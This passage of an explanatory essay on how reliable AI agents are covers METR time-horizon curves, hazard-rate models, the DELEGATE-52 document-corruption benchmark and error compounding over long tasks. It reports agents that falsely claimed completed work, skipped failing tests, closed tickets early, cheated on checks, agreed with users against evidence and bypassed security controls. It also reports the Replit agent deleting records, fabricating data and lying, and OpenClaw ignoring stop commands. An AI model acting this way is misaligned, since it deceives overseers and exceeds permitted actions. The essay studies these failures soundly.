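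In about one failure in ten, the agent had reported doing something that it hadn't done. One agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that one hadn't been changed. Other agents did what a task literally required without achieving its purpose. One that was asked to make failing software tests pass marked them to be skipped. Another, judged on how fast it resolved customers' support requests, began closing them before the customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A firm that counted tests passed or requests closed would record all of this as success, and its average success rate would be too high.

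Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to read short accounts of different failures and rate them. The types they considered most serious were generally the ones they thought would be hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Bypassing a security control and exposing private information ranked as the most serious, but few participants had encountered either one. Five of the 17 asked about bypassed controls had seen it happen, as had one of the 14 asked about exposed information, but 15 of 17 had seen an agent agree with them against the evidence.

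These numbers don't measure how often agents fail. People choose what to post on Reddit, and they are more likely to write about a striking or infuriating failure than a dull one. Most of the posts came from communities interested in programming or in running AI models. The survey participants used agents heavily, and their ratings of how noticeable a failure would be are untested opinions. People can also report only the failures they notice, a problem that a bigger sample wouldn't solve. If serious failures are harder to notice, both the posts and the survey will undercount them. The low figure for bypassed security controls could mean either that this is rare or that users seldom find out.

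The practical lesson for anyone delegating work is to check the result directly. One participant routinely reviewed the code changes themselves before accepting them, because the agent's summary couldn't be trusted. This takes longer than reading the summary, which raises the cost of a check in the break-even formula, but a check that relies on the agent's own account may catch very little.

### Accidents

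Published accounts of accidents give some idea of how bad the worst failures can be. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells *Fortune*'s account of the Replit case of July 2025. An entrepreneur spent days building a business application with Replit's coding agent, and wrote his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of company executives from the database. It also made up 4,000 user records and falsely told him that the lost data was unrecoverable.

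In another case Huang describes, a researcher at Meta let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it kept deleting messages until she shut the program down herself. Both users had set limits in writing, but both agents still had the technical ability to exceed them. A read-only copy of the mailbox or the database would have prevented the damage even if the instructions were lost.

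An AI can also do costly harm by giving wrong information. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. He bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to pay damages. The amount was small, but a chatbot can repeat the same wrong answer to every customer who asks.

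Accidents like these show that a failure is possible and how much damage it can do, but not how likely it is. To estimate the rate, we would need to know how many times people have given agents similar access without an accident. One deleted database in 10,000 projects would be alarming, but one in 100 million might be better than human programmers manage. News coverage favours dramatic cases, and firms have good reasons to keep their own accidents quiet, so the number of published cases could mislead in either direction.

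Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have revealed such weaknesses before release. For example, testing whether an agent still obeys a ban on deleting a database when the ban is reworded might have given warning of the Replit accident. This is plausible, but they made the argument after the incidents and didn't test the agents involved.

### Does reliability come with capability?

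One argument is that reliability doesn't need to be measured or pursued separately, because it will come as models improve. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and it would be justified in being certain of every answer.

The Princeton results support this view more than their headline suggests. On Princeton University's leaderboard, more accurate agents are nearly always more reliable, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. The claim that reliability "lags" accuracy is about the size of the gains, which is hard to compare across different scales. An agent that failed every task and predicted each failure would get full marks for outcome consistency and predictability, so reliability scores start high and have less room to rise. Between the least and the most accurate agents, the failure rate drops from 83% to 20%, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect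 1 drops from 0.31 to 0.15, a smaller but not trivial improvement.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only when accuracy is close to perfect, which current agents are far from being. Until then, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. On their leaderboard, one agent completes 79% of tasks and another 80%, but the first breaks a rule in 6% of tasks and the second in 1%. A firm choosing on accuracy alone would miss the difference in rule-breaking, which could matter more than anything else on the leaderboard if the agent issues refunds.

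The two sides also disagree about how much agents still need to improve. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before it stopped mattering how they fail. Going from 80% to 99.9% means cutting failures by a factor of 200. They concede that if the trend in their first results continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a judgement that their results can't test, because the agents they studied are too far below 99%.

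Even if failures become that rare, losses may not shrink at the same pace, because people give better agents bigger jobs. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied, complaints about agents ignoring instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of failures over 18 months, while a growing share concerned agents that ran on without making progress, wasted resources or stopped too soon. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users may have started delegating larger and more complex tasks as agents got better at following instructions. If a firm goes from trusting its agent with $50 orders to trusting it with $50,000 orders, the failure rate must fall by a factor of 1,000 to keep the expected loss per order the same.

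## How do small error rates add up over a long task?

Bigger jobs usually have more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose the firm asks its agent to close the month's accounts. The job takes 100 steps, such as matching a bank statement or entering an exchange rate, and a mistake at any one of them makes the final figures wrong. If the agent gets each of n steps right with probability p, it gets the whole job right with probability

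p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, and it is more likely than not to have made a mistake by step 69. To complete the whole task correctly 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time, which means making mistakes 100 times less often.

The formula for pass^k looks the same, but it counts separate tasks. An agent that gets one invoice in eight wrong has still paid the other seven, whereas one wrong exchange rate makes the whole set of accounts wrong. Similarly, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could split the problems between them.

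The formula assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent and that the agent never repairs one. If mistakes cluster in certain jobs, more of the jobs come out right. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in half of the months and gets 2% of steps wrong in the other half. Its average is still 1% per step, but 57% of the accounts are now correct instead of 37%. Whether or not mistakes are independent, the chance of making at least one is never more than the sum of the chances at each step. An agent that gets one step in 10,000 wrong will spoil at most 1% of its 100-step jobs.

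Fixing mistakes can help even more. If the agent notices and fixes 90% of its own mistakes before they do any harm, one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and about 90% of the jobs succeed. For 99% of the jobs to succeed, it would have to fix 99% of its mistakes.

But an agent can't repair a payment that has already gone out or a database that has no backup. The firm in an earlier example could accept an irreversible loss on no more than one task in ten million. If each task has 100 steps at which such a loss could happen, the limit is one step in a billion.

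### How METR fits a time horizon

For most real jobs, nobody knows how many steps there are or how often an agent gets each one right. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

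METR fits a curve to the results. It gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. Once h and β are known, the horizon for any other success rate p follows from them:

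h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, this comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR reads both horizons off one curve instead of measuring the 80% horizon separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a change in the results at one end can move the horizons elsewhere.

In METR's analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but sometimes failed at very short tasks, and those failures made the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. One of METR's researchers has recommended using a more flexible curve to estimate horizons at higher success rates when there are enough tasks to fit it.

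The task lengths are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about seven.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He pictured a long task as a series of subtasks that must all succeed, and assumed that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the work, counted in human working time. The chance of failing in the next stretch of work, given no failure so far, is the *hazard rate*. Ord's assumption is that it stays constant, which gives

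S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the same as the p^n formula, but it doesn't require dividing the task into steps.

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two, though he compared the fits only by eye. His curve implies that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%.

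The two curves differ more at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, they imply the following:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 2.1 hours | 2 minutes |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 20 seconds |

All of these figures are extrapolations from an assumed 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure. Opus 4.6 does have a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's fitted curve for it has a slope of roughly 0.6 and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The half-life model would predict 3.9 hours, more than three times as long. Other reasonable curves that METR tried on recent models raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, which would still leave Opus 4.6 well short of 3.9 hours.

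A model that completes half of its 12-hour tasks can have a 99% horizon of only 20 seconds because it sometimes fails at very short tasks, as people do. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts, so one of the curves it tried never rises above 99.5%. If that curve were right, no task would be short enough for the model to succeed 99.9% of the time, so it would have no 99.9% horizon.

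The choice of curve also affects forecasts of when agents will be reliable at tasks of a given length. Under the half-life model, the 50% horizon must double about six times before the 99% horizon reaches the length that the 50% horizon has now. With a log-logistic slope of 0.6, it must double 11 times. If horizons double every four months and the shape of the curve doesn't change, that takes about two years under the half-life model and nearly four under the log-logistic model.

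### Why a 50% horizon doesn't show what to delegate

If a firm ignored METR's warning and delegated every job shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, many would fail, and the firm couldn't tell from the horizon which ones. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. It was like agent A on about two-thirds of these tasks and like agent B on the others.

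The firm's own jobs may also be unlike METR's. Every task in the suite is self-contained, with instructions a newcomer could follow, and METR says a two-hour task is best thought of as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the business might need much less time. Closing the accounts could depend on things nobody has written down, such as which customer always pays late. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly.

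Even within METR's suite, length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly changed between two minutes and 30 minutes. Raising the 50% horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a firm shouldn't expect an agent to do much better at five-minute tasks than at 20-minute ones.

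Statisticians disagree about how much this variation lowers the horizons at high success rates. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) separates tasks of typical difficulty for their length from tasks drawn at random. At 80% success, hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. His model gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks but only 48 seconds on random ones. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. A firm that doesn't know in advance which tasks are hard needs the figure for random tasks.

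METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variation because they fit it to all the tasks of each length together. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to describe METR's figure as one for typical tasks, but stood by his own estimates. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for differences in difficulty. METR's 80% figures could therefore be several times too high or half what they should be, and a firm would be unwise to rely on them for a high-stakes decision.

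Newer models are harder to measure. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Metavert reports that the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest is the most relevant to a firm, since an agent that cheats to pass a check hasn't done the job.

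METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Success at work that a program can mark may therefore be a poor guide to success at work that calls for judgement. Naam makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's figures on its own research work. In those figures, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

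### Does the risk of failure fall as an agent works?

Under the half-life model, an agent that has worked for ten hours without a mistake is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just started. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long an agent typically lasts, and the shape κ sets how the hazard rate changes over time. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail.

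Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas AI models keep making random mistakes. Bigger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

The result persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), to give up the constant hazard rate. He also pointed out that the data provide little information about high reliability. Hamilton's Weibull curves and METR's log-logistic curves fit about equally well, but the Weibull curves give a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

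The trouble with reading a falling hazard from these curves is that METR doesn't watch agents fail partway through a task. It compares short tasks with *different*, longer ones. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's hazard rate is constant on every task. Its average success rates would be:

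| Task length | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 74% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 44% |

With a single half-life of four hours, the agent would succeed at only 25% of the eight-hour tasks. By the four-hour mark, it has already failed nearly all the hard tasks, and its remaining successes are almost all on easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages might therefore conclude that the agent becomes steadier after a few hours of work. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. He also noted that METR's results for people combine individuals of different ability, which could make their hazard appear to fall in the same way.

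Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from a different mixture of tasks on which the hazard rises. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities, because they produce identical curves. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted κ was 0.53, which taken at face value would mean a falling hazard.

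Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. In the example above, the agent succeeds at an easy four-hour task 93% of the time and at a hard one 6% of the time. The chance that two attempts both succeed is 87% for an easy task and 0.4% for a hard one, or 44% on average. That is also the average success rate for a single attempt at an eight-hour task, because when the hazard is constant on each task, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task of the same difficulty that is twice as long.

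Succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task more than twice as long if the hazard falls during the task, or less than twice as long if it rises. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records of individual attempts to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, two successes were only as hard as one success on a task 18% to 35% longer, which points to a rising hazard. Nguyen and Fithian had already noticed the pattern behind this result. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome, whereas they would have expected about 60% if attempts were independent and only length determined the chance of success.

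The newer data are less clear. Zhao's most careful comparison uses only attempts made at different times. It was possible for five of the ten leading models, and three of those five showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten showed a clearly rising hazard. But none of the main analyses of either dataset showed a clearly falling one.

These estimates depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Attempts at the same task must be independent once its difficulty is taken into account. If a faulty server spoils several attempts at once, their shared failure will make the hazard appear to rise. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and the log-logistic curve must be right. A four-hour task must also be like the first four hours of an eight-hour one. If longer tasks are harder throughout, the hazard could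 appear to rise even though the agent is no more likely to fail late in a task than early.

Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint. Zhao reports having checked the proofs but says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. The negative result is easier to trust than the rest, because the example with two kinds of task shows the same thing in a few lines of arithmetic. Hamilton and Ord may still be right that hazards fall, but the curves they fitted don't establish it. Experiments that vary the length of the same piece of work test this more directly.

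### Retrying and splitting up the work

The best way for the firm to organise a long job depends on which side of the dispute is right. Suppose closing the accounts takes a person 12 hours and the agent succeeds half the time. The firm could split the job into 12 one-hour parts and start a fresh agent on each. It could also have someone check every part and let the agent redo any wrong part once. The table assumes that a fresh start returns the hazard to its initial level, that the checks catch every mistake and that a failed attempt does no harm.

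| Hazard during a task | One 12-hour run | 12 parts, unchecked | 12 parts, checked and redone once if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (κ = 0.6) | 50% | 15% | 78% |
| Stays constant | 50% | 50% | 96% |
| Rises (κ = 2) | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |

If the hazard falls as the task goes on, splitting the job without checks does harm, because each fresh agent repeats the risky early stage. If the hazard is constant, splitting makes no difference by itself, and all of the benefit comes from the checks. If it rises, fresh starts help even without checks. The firm would therefore be taking a risk if it split the work without checking the parts.

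Splitting the job and checking each part works better than a single run in all three cases. It also does at least slightly better than redoing the whole job once after a failure, which would raise the success rate to 75% in each case. With a constant hazard, the agent would repeat less than one hour of work on average, compared with six if it redid the whole job. But the firm has to pay for 12 checks instead of one. The parts also have to be separable, and a fresh agent may not know what the previous one learned. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

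Retrying helps less if the agent fails because it can't do some of the tasks. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where METR found mixed results, its average success rate is 50%. Allowing a second attempt after each failure raises that to only 58%, rather than the 75% it would reach if every task had the same 50% success rate. No number of attempts would raise it above 67%. Zhao's results and the agreement between attempts that Nguyen and Fithian found both suggest that agents behave more like this on METR's tasks than like the half-life model with a single rate for every task.

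Checks still help when the agent can't do part of a job. If the agent fails twice at the foreign-currency entries, for example, someone will see this and can do those entries by hand while the agent does the rest. Without the checks, the firm would learn only that the final accounts were wrong, and might repeat the 12-hour run and get the same result.

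## What goes wrong when an AI works through many steps?

If a clerk splits a ledger into a separate file for each type of expense and then merges the files, the result should be the original ledger. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) used this idea to measure how much AI models damage a document over a long series of edits. Unlike METR's tests, the experiment follows the same piece of work as it gets longer.

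Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document that professionals work with, from accounts and recipes to music notation and computer code. It has 310 sets of real files, each with five to ten editing tasks, and every task has a matching instruction that reverses it. A model carries out the edit in one session and the reverse edit in another, with no memory of the first. A perfect editor would return the original document, so the researchers can score a model without writing the correct answer to every task.

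Each kind of document has its own program that compares the contents and ignores harmless differences in form. A model can change 200 grams of butter in a recipe to 0.2 kilograms without losing marks, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score sharply.

Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions. The documents were up to about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the models also received related files that they didn't need. By the end, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 had lost an average of 50%. The table shows the share of content that survived for six of the models.

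| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Scores after two interactions put the 19 models in nearly the same order as the final scores do (a rank correlation of 0.97), but they are a poor guide to how much a model will go on to lose. Four models were within a point of each other after two interactions, at about 91%, and finished anywhere from 48% to 64%. A firm that tried two edits with GPT-5 and two with Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to prefer Kimi.

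How well a model preserves a document also depends on the kind of document and the kind of edit. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work on a kind of document if at least 98% of the content survives all 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met this standard for Python code, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it for only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. Models generally did worse on ordinary prose than on highly structured files, and worse on edits that reorganise a whole document than on small local ones.

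Longer documents increased the losses, and the effect grew as the work went on. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 97% on 1,000-token documents and 90% on 10,000-token documents after two interactions. After 20, the scores were 91% and 60%. Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's score by less than half a point at first but by six points by the end. Tests with few interactions, short documents and no unneeded files would therefore miss much of the damage.

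Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing them and running code. All four did worse than without tools, by an average of six percentage points, though GPT-5.4 lost only three. With tools, the models had to process two to five times as much text. An agent that can search and replace can change one line of a ledger without retyping the rest, but these models still wrote files out by hand more often than they edited them with code.

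These tools were basic. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a reply to discussion of the paper, points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking procedures and specialised software, but doesn't say by how much. It also stresses that the benchmark measures whether content survives, not whether users get what they wanted.

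The set-up could exaggerate the losses, because people rarely undo every edit they ask for, and some would notice the damage and stop. But models carried out only part of the instruction in about one edit in six, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse, so the losses could also look too small. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones may well do better, since GPT-5.4 kept 71.5% of the content while GPT-4o, tested in a version 16 months older, kept 14.7%.

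### A few large failures

In individual runs, most of the damage to a document happens in large drops, although the averages suggest gradual wear. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least ten percentage points. These failures account for 81% to 97% of all the damage, depending on the model. Between failures, the models often return a nearly perfect document.

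Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38.1% of its runs. Critical failures lowered its score by 19.2 points averaged over all runs, so they must have lowered it by an average of about 50 points in the runs that had any. Smaller losses averaged three points per run. (Together these exceed the final loss of 19.1 points because scores sometimes go back up.) If a firm reads "19% of content lost", it would be more accurate to imagine most of its documents nearly intact and more than a third missing about half their content than to imagine all of them slightly damaged.

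The timing of the failures is also informative. Gemini had a critical failure on the first round trip in 6.5% of runs. If every round trip carried the same risk, whatever the document, the share of runs with at least one critical failure after ten round trips would be

1 − (1 − 0.065)^10 = 49%

The actual share was 38.1%, so the failures weren't spread evenly over runs and rounds. The constant rate fits the first six round trips well, predicting that 33% of runs would have had a critical failure by then, when 32% had. After that, failures became rarer. Among runs that had not yet had a critical failure, about 6% had their first in each of the first six round trips, compared with about 2% in each of the last four.

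Repetition probably explains some of this. Most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so most runs had to repeat some in the later round trips. A run that reached that stage without a critical failure had already completed every edit once. When Laban and colleagues made GPT-5.4 repeat a single edit for all ten round trips, it kept 87% of the content, compared with 67% when the edits varied.

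Like METR's tasks, documents differ in difficulty, and the ones a model handles badly tend to fail early, which leaves the easier ones. This pattern is clearer for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Gemini. Opus had a critical failure on the first round trip in 13.7% of runs. At a constant rate, 52% of runs would have had one after five round trips, but only 40% did, and no edit had been repeated by then.

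Neither explanation implies that a model gets more careful as it works. A firm that needs a different edit every day wouldn't benefit from repetition, so its losses might not slow down in the same way. Even with repeated edits, GPT-5.4's score kept falling when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, reaching 59%.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Each session in DELEGATE-52 starts afresh, so the model gets the damaged document but no record of its earlier work. An agent that spends hours on one job usually has such a record. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether mistakes in that record cause further mistakes.

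The task was deliberately simple. The model has a list that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. This requires no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

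Some decline in overall accuracy is inevitable when small error rates compound over many turns, but the models also became less accurate on each turn as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Earlier errors in the total therefore can't explain the drop in per-turn accuracy.

The cause could have been either the growing length of the record or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. With a flawless history, the largest models still had nearly perfect accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did on that turn.

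Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models performed better with long records but were still prone to self-conditioning.

By contrast, Qwen3 models set to reason before answering were about as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their training, which rewards correct results, may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers. For models without reasoning, deleting the old record helped, but instructing them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

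Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers without it, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 and be right at least 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432.

The evidence that reasoning prevents self-conditioning comes from one family of models and an artificial task. Reasoning also doesn't repair mistakes a model has already made. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 lost about half the content in DELEGATE-52, where they had no record of earlier answers to copy. If a model entered a wrong exchange rate in the firm's accounts in an earlier session, a model that opens the file later may have no reason to doubt the rate.

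In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which is separate from the study of Reddit posts, Mittal (2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine mostly older or smaller models on artificial tasks. The task most like an agent's normal work was to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next one. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but no model succeeded in more than a third of its runs when it had 16.

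For some models, the drop was much steeper than a constant error rate would produce. Qwen2.5-72B followed eight links successfully 87% of the time. With a constant error rate, it would have succeeded 76% of the time at 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. These percentages are consistent with only 15 runs at each length, so they are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

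Across all the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and models rarely recovered after making an error. Some of this decline may come from earlier mistakes carried forward, since one wrong balance in a ledger makes the next one wrong too. Still, both studies suggest that the risk of failure can rise during a task, as Zhao's analysis did for several leading models. They are weaker evidence about today's agents, most of which reason before they act.

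Shortening an agent's record doesn't always help, even when the record contains mistakes. When Mittal shortened the models' records while keeping the number of steps the same, success fell faster as tasks got longer. This appears to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that deleting the record helped. A likely reason is that a record contains both past mistakes and information the agent still needs. The OpenClaw agent, for example, lost the instruction to wait for approval.

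Mittal's projections for real work are unreliable. Mittal projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks from an average accuracy of 61% per step, using the rule that success rates multiply. But that rule gives 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2%.

### Recovery and silent errors

Many mistakes don't ruin a job, because the agent notices and repairs them. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent up to 12 hours to improve on the methods in each of five AI research projects. About 15% of its actions ended in an error, such as a program that wouldn't run. If every error had been fatal, a run of just 20 actions would have had a 4% chance of success, but 12 of the 15 runs produced a valid result on the main part of the project. The results were seldom good, however, and only one beat the best method the agent had been given to start from.

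An agent can recover in this way when its mistake produces a signal, such as a program crash, a failed test or a rejected payment, because it can read the message and try something else. After a silent error, everything appears to work. In another ResearchGym run, the agent wrote software to generate extra training data, but the software never generated any. Although the log showed a count of zero at every checkpoint, no error message stopped the work, and the final score was less than 2% of the original researchers'.

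Agents can also misread signals. One checked a training job more than 55 times without noticing that it had stalled, even though the log kept showing the same line. Another saw an error report and kept waiting. A third took empty logs to mean that its three jobs had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.

Silent errors, which trigger no error message, limit how much an agent can recover. Suppose the agent that closes the firm's accounts gets 1% of its steps wrong, and half of these mistakes trigger an error message. Fixing every mistake that triggered a message would raise its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%. Responding better to messages couldn't raise it further, because the other 39% of the accounts would look finished and contain only silent errors.

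The agent would then fail less often, but nobody would get a warning when it did. The DELEGATE-52 results suggest a similar shift. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, at least 70% of the damage was missing content, which a person might notice because the document gets shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, only 22% to 27% of the damage was missing content, and the rest was content that was still in the document but wrong.

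Asking an AI to compare the finished document with the original may not reveal such errors. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well edited documents matched the originals in meaning. When the edited document and the original were of similar length, its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the true scores. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked much like the originals.

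A firm can turn some silent errors into visible ones by comparing the work with something the agent didn't produce. The cash balance in the accounts should match the bank's statement, and a ledger that the agent has split and merged should have as many entries as before. If the agent runs such a check before building on the result, it has a chance to fix the mistake. But each check catches only certain mistakes. Both of these checks would pass even if the agent had credited a payment to the wrong customer.

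## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

If checks miss some errors, the firm might test the agent to show that it makes few. Suppose the firm gives it 100 orders for machine parts and finds no mistakes. This is weak evidence, because an agent that gets 3% of orders wrong has about a 5% chance of completing 100 without a mistake. Before the firm can stop checking, it needs an agent that gets fewer than one in 2,000 orders wrong.

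If an agent fails at rate p and its trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the solution is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7. The table shows how many trials the firm would need for some failure rates from earlier examples.

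| Failure rate to rule out | Trials, if none fails | Trials, if one fails |
|---|---|---|
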